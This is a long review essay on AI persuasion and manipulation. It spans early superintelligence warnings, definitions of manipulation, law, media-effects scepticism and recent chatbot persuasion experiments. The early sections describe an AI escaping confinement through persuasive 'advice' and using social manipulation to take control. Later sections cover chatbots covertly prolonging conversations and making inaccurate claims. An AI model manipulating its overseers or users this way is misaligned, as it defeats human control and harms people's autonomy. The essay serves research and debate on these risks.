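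Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, he argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using their results safely, but Vinge replied that a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually think of "helpful advice" that also set it free. His case did not depend on persuasion, and an edited version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), leaves out the point about advice. He also distrusted built-in rules, because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its rivals, and that competition would favour the more dangerous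 machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, focused on what such a machine would want. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that people overestimate how well they understand AI. One of his examples was the old pulp-magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that the woman would be attractive to any viewer, but attractiveness depends on the viewer's mind, and a giant insect has no reason to share human tastes. Yudkowsky argued that people should not expect a machine to want what they want either, because its mind could be more alien than any insect's.

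His example also suggests a difficulty for the machine. A salesman can guess what will tempt a customer partly by considering what would tempt himself. A machine with nothing like human motives would have to learn what persuades people by studying them, perhaps through the many things they have written about themselves.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. One was social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what suited it. The others were strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. A member of the group pointed out that social manipulation could substitute for the last of these,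 since an AI that was good enough at it could get human AI researchers to help.

Bostrom defined the superpowers relative to other agents nearby. A machine might therefore have overwhelming influence over people who face it alone, but much less over people who have an equally capable adviser.

### The argument and its weakest premise

Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People will eventually build machines that surpass them in general intellectual ability.
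2. Persuasive skill keeps rising with general ability, well past the level of the best human persuaders.
3. At least one such machine will have goals that people would resist if they understood them.
4. That machine will be able to talk to people who control something it needs.

Therefore the machine could get those people to do what it wants while they believe that they decided for themselves.

Good supplied the first premise, and Vinge and Yudkowsky gave reasons for the third. The fourth is easy to accept, because a machine that nobody can talk to would not be much use.

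The argument depends mainly on its second premise. That premise follows from Good's definition if persuasion is an intellectual activity, because the machine he defines surpasses people in *all* such activities. But defending the first premise then requires showing that people will build a machine that is better at persuasion too, and its success at chess or engineering would not establish that.

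Even if a machine can persuade better than people, it is unclear how much better it could be. A perfect player of noughts and crosses beats beginners but can only draw with a careful opponent, however intelligent the player is. Similarly, a gifted salesman will struggle to sell a grand piano to someone who has no room for one. If the listener mostly sets the limit on persuasion, a machine could reach that limit and still have only slightly more influence than a good human advocate.

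Vinge himself gave a reason to doubt that more thinking always brings more skill. He distinguished a mind that is merely faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Speed seems especially unhelpful in conversation, because a machine learns nothing more about the listener until the listener replies, however fast it thinks in the meantime. It also needs people, or a good imitation of them, to practise persuasion on, whereas a checkers program can practise against itself.

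Bostrom's version of the premise is easier to defend. According to the reading group's summary, an AI with strong skills in AI research might build its own social skills. Persuasive ability then doesn't have to rise automatically with general ability, as long as a capable engineer can build it. But the machine might go through a stage in which it is a brilliant engineer with poor social skills, and people might notice what it was working on.

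Bostrom's argument in the chapter starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals because of slightly better mental faculties, which suggests that a much greater intelligence would bring extreme power. *Superintelligence 8* mentions that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised this claim. A member of the reading group asked whether the human advantage might instead come from specific improvements in storing and communicating information. If so, general intelligence brings less power than Bostrom supposed. But this offers little reassurance about persuasion, because communication would then be the source of human power, and a machine that communicates unusually well would have some of that power.

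### What counts as manipulation by a machine

The argument about superintelligence needs a machine with superhuman skill. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, asked a more modest question, which was how to tell whether an existing kind of system manipulates people when its designers never meant it to. They reviewed earlier definitions by philosophers and computer scientists and found that these depended on four things:

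- **Incentive.** Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives during training.
- **Intent.** One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not credit the system with a mind or excuse its designers.
- **Covertness.** The person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
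- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off. By one definition that the article discusses, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it.

In an invented example, a woman spends the evening telling a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. Near midnight she types that she is going to bed. The chatbot wishes her good night and adds that it has just noticed something about her sister that she may have missed, and she stays for another hour.

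Nobody can tell from the reply whether the chatbot had an incentive to keep her there, because that depends on how the company trained it. Carroll and colleagues describe how to work this out with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through the things they affect, to the quantity that training increases. If the company rewarded long conversations, arrows run from the reply to the woman's curiosity, then to her next message, then to the reward. The system therefore has an incentive to influence her curiosity, because the path to the reward passes through it.

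If the company instead paid people to rate each reply, the path runs through the raters' impressions, so the model has an incentive to sound good to them, and they may approve of an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. Or the remark may have come from imitation. Many characters in novels mention one more thing at the door, and a model trained on novels can reproduce the trick without being rewarded for it. The diagram is also hard to draw, because someone has to decide, for example, where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet applied the method to language models.

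An incentive does not show intent, since a system may have had too little data or training to learn which behaviour is rewarded. Carroll and colleagues take up a suggestion from Kenton and colleagues, who roughly define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. To test this, researchers could keep training the chatbot in a simulation where teasing remarks make users leave. If it kept making the remarks, they would probably be a habit, but if it switched to whatever now kept people talking, it would look much more like a system pursuing long conversations. Researchers would need to examine many replies, because any single one could be an accident. Other definitions of intent require knowing what the system expected to happen and how much it valued each outcome, both of which are hard to determine for a language model.

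The woman knows that she is talking to a program and can read every word it produces, but she may not know that the company gains if she stays. In that case the aim is hidden, although the source is not. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance should count as covertness. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its makers trained it, or that any system is operating at all. If ignorance of the inner workings were enough, even a soup recipe would be covert, because the chatbot's designers don't fully understand how it produces one. Asking the woman whether the system had tried to keep her there would not settle much, because she could be wrong about what it was doing and the question might lead her to say yes.

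Harm is the hardest of the four to judge. She lost an hour's sleep, but the remark may have helped end the quarrel. Whether she is worse off depends on whether the alternative was a plain good night, an evening without a chatbot, or a phone call to a friend who would have kept her up until two. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem in attempts to measure how recommender systems change people. People also change without these systems, often for the better, and choosing a baseline requires judging which changes are acceptable.

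So the reply's aim was covert, and the company's records would show whether there was an incentive. Establishing intent and harm would take a research project. Outside researchers would have trouble doing one because companies rarely have a reason to give them access, since convincing evidence of manipulation would damage the company that had let them find it.

### Where the definitions disagree

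Whether the chatbot manipulated the woman depends on which of the four a definition requires. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, someone who knows about an attempt to influence them has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Most people would call a relative who openly uses guilt manipulative, but this view leaves no obvious place for her. Carroll and colleagues also cite a definition of coercion as limiting a person to one acceptable choice, which the relative does not do.

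Manipulation does not require falsehood, and Carroll and colleagues treat deception as only a special case of it. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane can tell him about real recent crashes.

Some researchers have tried to avoid arguments about harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition includes a tutoring program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, because the program is meant to influence what students believe about mathematics, even though the students may have asked for that influence.

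A more recent definition, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), is narrower in one way. It describes AI manipulation as a system covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions "toward an objective that is hidden from the user". This definition fits a shopping assistant that secretly favours a sponsor. It fits Lem's regulator less well, even if we imagine the regulator calming the public by having the news begin with sport, because the public knows that its goal is a stable society and only its methods are obscure. The four-part account fits such a case better, because it covers whether people are unaware of *how* the system is trying to change them.

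The new definition suits experiments because researchers can give a chatbot a hidden objective and see whether users' beliefs move towards it. It is less useful for finding unplanned manipulation, where there may be no written objective to compare the results with.

These definitions don't establish who is responsible for the chatbot's remark. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify society-wide harms from AI by asking about the people responsible, including whether they expected a large effect, expected serious risk or meant to hurt anyone. If many chatbots kept millions of people up at night, the harm would be "worse than expected" if the companies had thought the product safe. The same chatbot behaviour would be "willful indifference" if the companies had seen the problem in their data and accepted it for profit.

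### Manipulation in the law

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) examined the ban on "purposefully manipulative techniques" in the European Union's draft AI Act and proposed interpreting the phrase in terms of incentives, intent and covertness.

If "purposefully" refers only to the designers' purposes, the ban misses a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* avoids this by applying the word to the system, in the same minimal sense of intent that Carroll and colleagues use. In this sense, a system has a purpose if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards an objective, whether or not it reasons like a person. The ban would then cover a systematic pattern of manipulation but not a single manipulative reply that came about by chance.

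The same article accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The flattery experiment by Fogg and Nass suggests one way this could happen, since praise can work even on people who know it is empty.

Older areas of law have not settled whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading does not require proof of intent, yet courts still treat intent as important evidence, and there is little precedent for what it would mean in an algorithm. Rules on manipulation are also scattered across contract, consumer, competition and employment law, which makes a consistent account hard to give.

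Personalised messages create a separate problem of proof. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement. Lauren Willis, a legal scholar whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argued that this test fails when a company aims a message at one individual at one moment of the day. The remark about the sister would mean little to a reasonable stranger, and if it worked, it was because of what this woman had said an hour earlier. Willis also pointed out that a company producing so many messages may be unable to monitor them all or to recover a particular one when a court asks for it.

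### Who read whom

Part of the argument in present-day AI safety research can be traced directly to the early warnings. Vinge quoted Good at length. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, started from Good's 1965 article and cited Vinge. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) named both men, along with Alan Turing, John von Neumann and others, as people who had already discussed how likely an intelligence explosion was and what might follow. But they cited these earlier writers for the first premise, that machines will overtake people, and not for the claim that machines will be more persuasive than people.

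Wiener's documented influence is on the third premise. Critch and Russell credit his 1960 article with tracing the risk to the difficulty of ensuring that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people really prefer. They credit Good with the further warning that a machine might improve itself until people lost control. Their short history of the warnings also includes the novelist Samuel Butler and the playwright Karel Čapek, but not Lem or Weizenbaum. Wiener's separate fear that rulers would use machines to control populations belongs, according to Müller, to the history of digital ethics.

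Carroll and colleagues cite Fogg for naming the study of persuasive technology and for defining persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion. The citation appears in a section on ideas that border on manipulation, where his work helps them mark the limits of their subject. Taken literally, his definition excludes software that deceives its users. Kampik and colleagues later rewrote it to cover systems that affect behaviour "in or against the interests of its users".

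The problem Carroll and colleagues address, manipulation that no designer intended, is very close to the one in Lem's story of the regulator, but there is little sign that he influenced them. They explain it through training on clicks, watch time and human approval, which a reader could notice without Lem. The blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with anticipating much of modern AI, but also notes that few people noticed his book at the time.

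The trust Weizenbaum's secretary placed in ELIZA is a poor match for this warning, because ELIZA had no goal that her trust could serve. Reflexive control is much closer, because Bostrom's AI would also lead people to freely make the decisions it had chosen for them. The similarity isn't evidence that Bostrom took the idea from the Soviet theorists. Con artists and diplomats had been doing the same thing for centuries, and anyone who wondered what a very clever machine might do could have thought of it independently.

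## The case that machines would move minds very little

By the 1950s, American researchers who studied newspapers, radio and television had come close to saying that audiences themselves limit how far they can be persuaded. Political scientists have since tested the idea in real elections. These sceptics claimed that anyone who tries to change minds on a large scale will meet the same resistance, whereas the failures of Simulmatics and Vicary showed only that two firms had oversold their methods.

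### Klapper's protective net

After the First World War, people assumed that a message persuaded whoever was exposed to it. Krugman, writing about television advertising, gave the sociologist Joseph Klapper most of the credit for correcting this view. He also credited Raymond Bauer, who wrote articles such as "The Limits of Persuasion".

Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, proposed that the media rarely change an audience by themselves. They work alongside other influences, which usually lead people to keep the views they already have. In a study of the 1940 presidential campaign in Erie County, people whose opinion stayed the same or grew stronger outnumbered converts by about ten to one. In a study of Elmira voters in 1948, the ratio was nine to one.

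Klapper thought that people's existing views protect them from persuasion, because people mostly read and watch things they agree with, interpret the rest to fit their beliefs, and forget what does not suit them. Their friends and colleagues add to this protection. In an experiment by Kelley and Volkart, people tended to reject messages that went against the norms of a group they belonged to, and those who valued their membership most seemed to resist most. Klapper also pointed to German and North Korean soldiers who ignored American propaganda while their units held together but became receptive once the units fell apart.

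The same theory explains when the media do change minds. On a new issue, people have no settled opinion to defend and their group has no position, so a message can affect them directly. Propaganda that nobody opposes also tends to succeed, though Klapper thought this could happen only where almost everyone already accepted the view. The encyclopedia entry *Communication, Mass* points out that audiences also influence the media. According to Klapper, broadcasters who need a huge audience keep to what it already accepts.

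Klapper's book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) made these ideas famous in a cruder form. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* recalls countless student essays repeating "reinforcement, not change!" like a slogan. But according to Papacharissi, Klapper thought media effects could be indirect and long-term. In 1957 he had warned against "blindly minimizing the effects and potentialities of mass communication".

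The ten-to-one ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks. It counts people whose opinion stayed the same, whether the media had strengthened that opinion or they had never read a newspaper. Klapper left out most advertising and slow changes such as the growth of religious values. His evidence therefore applies more to election campaigns than to the gradual drift in Lem's story or the habits that software companies try to create.

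In *Media Sociology*, Gitlin objected that this kind of research overlooked the media's power to define what is normal and politically real. For example, if a newspaper never mentions a small party, its readers may never think of voting for that party, but a study that counts converts would miss this effect because the newspaper converted nobody.

### Chomsky's reply to Skinner

The psychologist B. F. Skinner believed that people's behaviour depends on their genes and on reinforcement, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, he argued that people's surroundings already control them and that experts should arrange those surroundings deliberately, for the good of society. He claimed that the "technology of behavior" needed to do this was available.

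Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, replied that no such technology existed. In his view, science had "not even the germs of an interesting hypothesis" about how human behaviour is determined. He argued that Skinner's claims were false if "reinforcement" was meant in its strict laboratory sense, and trivial if it was meant loosely. For example, Skinner translated "You should read *David Copperfield*" as "You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*", which Chomsky took to mean little more than that the reader would enjoy it.

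Chomsky's best example is persuasion, which Skinner considered a weak form of control that works by pointing to rewards. If persuasion only pointed to rewards, an argument would be just as convincing with its steps in random order. Arguments persuade rational people because the conclusion follows from the premises, and Skinner's theory had no way to describe this. Chomsky added that a doctor's convincing argument about lung cancer may change a patient's behaviour as much as any arrangement of rewards.

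Chomsky doubted the science of control but thought that persuasion sometimes works quite well. He also accepted that a tyrant can control people with threats or by withholding jobs, but that kind of control is open. He thought Skinner's doctrine was empty, but worried that the public might accept it because of the prestige of science and that it could then be used to justify authoritarian rule.

Chomsky's objection is strong against planners who need a theory of human behaviour, but weaker against a machine that learns by trial and error. Such a machine could try thousands of messages and keep the ones that worked, much as Samuel's checkers program had adjusted its weights. Chomsky also thought it possible that even complete knowledge of someone's genes and history would predict very little of what they do, which would limit the machine too. But this was speculation, and if scientists understood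 as little as he said, they could not know that the machine's effects would be small.

### Forty-nine field experiments

Klapper's critics could say that the campaigns he studied had cancelled each other out. Field experiments can answer this objection. Researchers choose at random which voters a real campaign will contact, then compare them with voters it leaves alone. Both groups live through the same election and see the same advertisements from the other side, so any average difference between them comes from the contact or from chance.

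Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such studies from the United States and added nine of their own, two of which did not assign voters at random. In the 40 earlier studies, campaign contact during the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, though the data were compatible with effects from a loss of 0.29 points to a gain of 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

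Few of the earlier studies had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers from door to door. In the randomised studies, it first recruited voters by mail for online surveys with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then gave some of them a political message and others a placebo message on a different subject. Afterwards, it surveyed the people in both groups who had answered the door. Everyone in the comparison had therefore spoken to a canvasser, whereas people who are sent a leaflet can throw it away unread.

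With these studies included, personal contact in the last two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The canvassers were evidently competent, because the same organisation had raised its candidate's support by about 11 points in a 2015 mayoral primary in Philadelphia.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters in a general election can learn what they need to know from the party label, and that by the last weeks of the campaign they have already heard nearly all the information they care to remember. Primaries and ballot measures have no such label. In ballot measure campaigns the average effect was 3.2 points, much larger than in general elections.

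Timing mattered too. One earlier study found that leaflets mailed months before state legislative elections initially raised support by three points. The effect was gone when researchers surveyed the same people closer to the election, and mailing the leaflets again at that point had no clear effect, even right away. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but that effect had also disappeared by election day.

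Working America may have found a way around the problem. It used its early experiments to find groups of voters who seemed easier to persuade, then sent its canvassers to them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes for president per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. That estimate comes from the two studies without random assignment, and they caution that such exceptions may be flukes.

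### Why effects shrink outside a survey

Survey experiments often find larger effects than these. In a survey experiment, people who have agreed to answer questions see a randomly chosen message and give their opinion straight afterwards. This is quick and cheap, and the random choice makes it a fair test of the message, but the conditions are unusually favourable to persuasion.

One difference between the survey and field experiments is how much attention people pay to the message. If only one person in five reads a leaflet, and it moves those readers by five points, the average effect on everyone who received it is one point. Inattention cannot explain the results from Ohio and the other states where canvassers spoke to voters in person. Competition matters there, because voters in a real campaign hear from both sides, while survey participants may see only one message. Survey experiments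 also usually ask about issues, on which many people have only a loose opinion, while the field experiments mostly asked about candidates.

Kalla and Broockman particularly emphasize timing. Researchers typically run survey experiments long before an election, or when there is no campaign, and measure the effect immediately. The Ohio canvassing would have looked like a success if nobody had surveyed the same people again later. A survey experiment can therefore accurately measure how a message affects someone who has just read it, but still poorly predict how that person will vote.

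### Mercier's vigilant listener

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris, claims more generally in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by politicians, advertisers or religious leaders.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier argued from evolution that both sides must benefit from communication on average, or one of them will evolve to stop taking part. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have ended up ignoring each other, much as chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans can safely learn so much from others because they are good at checking what they hear, an ability Mercier calls "open vigilance". According to Mercier (2017), people compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and means well, and evaluate the arguments.

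In his view, people who believe something false have usually heard the correct version and rejected it, so they are more often too stubborn than too gullible. Yet good arguments do persuade people. In experiments, people who get a logic puzzle wrong, as most do, change their minds quite easily when shown a proof of the right answer.

The evolutionary argument allows for more deception than Mercier's conclusion suggests. People can benefit on average from listening to others and still lose badly to one skilful liar. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that writers have exaggerated human gullibility, but doubts that deception is rare and mostly unsuccessful. Mercier conceded in 2017 that human defences might lag behind new challenges such as clever marketing and omnipresent propaganda. Vigilance also depends on knowing who is speaking and why, and the traveller in Lanier's example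 did not know this.

### What the sceptics predict for chatbots

Mercier is sceptical that AI will make misinformation much worse. The host of the interview summed up his guest's opinion of such stories as "mostly nonsense", though he was somewhat less dismissive himself. Klapper and Chomsky were writing long before modern chatbots, but taken together, the sceptics' arguments imply fairly specific predictions:

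1. In the last two months of a general election, a conversation with a chatbot will change a candidate's support on election day by no more than a point or two on average.
2. It will have larger effects on unfamiliar issues, especially where no party has told its supporters what to think.
3. Much of any effect measured straight after the conversation will fade within weeks if people go on hearing from the other side.
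4. When a chatbot does change minds, it will mostly do so with arguments and information that people find convincing. Psychological tricks will add little.

A chatbot that shifted opinion on an obscure tax by ten points in an afternoon would therefore not refute the sceptics, but one that moved votes for president by five points in October would be strong evidence against them if the effect lasted until election day.

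### A machine that answers back

The best reply to the sceptics is that most of their evidence comes from one-way messages in competitive campaigns. If a voter thinks a tax cut will close her local school, a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can ask her why, find the relevant figures and respond to her next objection.

Mercier's own explanation supports this reply. He told 80,000 Hours that people sensibly ignore much of what they hear from the media and politicians, partly because they "can't really exchange arguments" with those trying to convince them. He thinks that in conversations with friends and colleagues, people mostly change their minds when they should. People can exchange arguments with a chatbot. Mercier could answer that they would then be responding to good arguments, which is no cause for alarm, but a machine with a hidden aim could use sound arguments for one side and leave out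 those for the other.

The canvassing studies weaken the reply, because canvassers talk to people too. Working America's canvassers asked voters which issue was most urgent to them and then explained the candidates' records on it, but they still changed few votes near a general election. Conversation alone seems not to be enough, so a chatbot would need something a canvasser with a script lacks, such as a detailed answer to almost any objection or the ability to keep talking for an hour. Kalla and Broockman allowed that campaigns might develop more effective messages. But if party loyalty is the main obstacle, better answers may not help much.

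People also have to talk to a machine before it can influence them. Klapper's selective exposure suggests that a political party's own chatbot would mostly attract people who already supported that party. A general-purpose assistant would not face this barrier, because people of every party would already be using it to plan meals and write letters.

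## How far machines can move opinion, and whether targeting helps

Researchers have begun to test the sceptics' predictions by having chatbots argue with thousands of people. Probably the largest trial ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the statement by text with one of 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots) that the researchers had told to argue for one side, while a control group had no conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again. An effect of 10 points means people who talked to the model ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its side than the control group.

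### What made a chatbot persuasive

The trial supports the idea that a machine that can hold a conversation persuades people more than a leaflet does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, moved readers by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from interaction, so the advantage may depend on how researchers set up the conversation.

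The British team also varied the models, their instructions and what they knew about the participant.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, for freely available models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
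| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reply-picking method resembles the machine that might escape Chomsky's objection to Skinner, because it learns what works without any theory of human behaviour. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. People without much money could therefore use this kind of trial and error to make a chatbot more persuasive, though it added little to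 models that were already good.

The instructions covered eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser gets people to talk about their own experience. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The sceptics had predicted that chatbots would change minds with information and that psychological tricks would add little, and so far they seem to be right.

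### More claims, less accuracy

A good deal of the information was wrong. The researchers used a language model with web access to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

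Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they started out opposed. About 30 per cent of that chatbot's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average chatbot in the trial.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of false claims rose slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims at once.

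### When the question is a candidate

Changing support for a candidate is harder than changing an opinion on policy. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates, Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversation raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one point.

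A month later, about a third of the effect remained, or less than one point. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the immediate effect reached double digits. Kalla and Broockman had found the same pattern with human canvassers.

According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiment's aim was not covert. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

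### Against the best human persuaders

The warning about advanced AI assumes that a machine could become more persuasive than the most persuasive people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in a series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants discussed a policy with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

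The AI systems moved their partners by an average of about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online moved theirs by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. The strongest human group at first was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who averaged 8.3 points. They had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

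The researchers then had 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, study its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. These debaters then scored 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and the AI was still about four points ahead.

The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages and delays like theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage apparently came from how much it could say, not from a deeper understanding of people.

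This result weakens the warning in one respect, because the machine's win can be explained without superhuman psychological insight and so provides little evidence about whether such insight is possible. But it also supports the warning, because a machine that can answer every objection at length, instantly and without tiring has a real advantage even over an equally clever human. Fogg had already listed persistence among the strengths of computers as persuaders.

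These findings fit Mercier's account of vigilance less well. He thinks people are good at checking what others tell them, but participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. Mercier could reply that nobody can look up 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and that people would reject a falsehood that contradicted something they knew. That may be true, but it would mean vigilance offers little protection against plausible falsehoods on subjects people know little about, including much of politics.

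### From opinions to money, and the months afterwards

In a further experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased donations by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence. The sums were small, but they show that the AI could change behaviour as well as answers on a scale.

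The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, most of them about ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political views, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

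The sceptics expected much of any effect to fade within weeks, and in the earlier British trial only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Still, a change of nearly two points after ten months is more than one might expect from a single conversation of about 14 minutes. Such a lasting change also makes it unlikely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

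### Targeting by personality

Many people who feared persuasion by computer thought it would depend on knowing the individual. The researchers Packard described looked for hidden anxieties, and Simulmatics sorted voters into 480 types. Social media made it possible to try something similar on each user individually.

In 2017, Matz and colleagues reported that people responded better to Facebook advertisements that matched their personality. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes the work as a field experiment with more than 3.5 million people, focused on extraversion and openness to experience. An advertiser might, for example, show a picture of a party to outgoing people and a quieter picture to shy ones.

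Critics objected that the comparison was not a true experiment, because Facebook decided who saw which advertisement. Its system shows each one to the people it predicts will respond, and the same person may see several versions. If the system showed the party picture to the outgoing people who were most likely to buy, the match would look effective even if those people would have bought the product after seeing either picture. Another critic counted clicks and found that the matched advertisements did better in only two of five tests, about what chance would produce. That standard is a little harsh, because advertisements with a small real advantage would also do worse in some tests. Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's system was very unlikely to explain a pattern they had found in several studies with different methods.

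Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made targeting notorious. Its accusers said it had used people's data without their consent to target voters in the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017 and reported on the investigation in a letter to a parliamentary committee (ICO, 2020). According to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*, the regulator thought the firm's models were exaggerated and probably inaccurate. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, as saying the firm's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology".

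City AM's *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules* quotes her as finding nothing to change her view that the firm was not involved in the referendum campaign. But Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) criticised pro-Brexit figures for presenting a letter of limited scope as if it cleared everyone of wrongdoing. The criticism is fair, and the letter can't settle claims that the firm swayed the vote either. A regulator that examines a firm's files can learn what the firm built and whether it broke the law, but not how many voters changed their minds.

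Lepore believed that later companies had done well what Simulmatics did badly. Cambridge Analytica is a poor example, since it seems to have oversold its models much as Simulmatics did.

### Why the newer targeting studies disagree

Language models brought the idea back, because they can write a different message for each person at almost no cost. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that personalised messages written by ChatGPT influenced people's attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. Some other favourable evidence is less direct. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, participants rated how persuasive ten advertisements seemed, and people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their own view.

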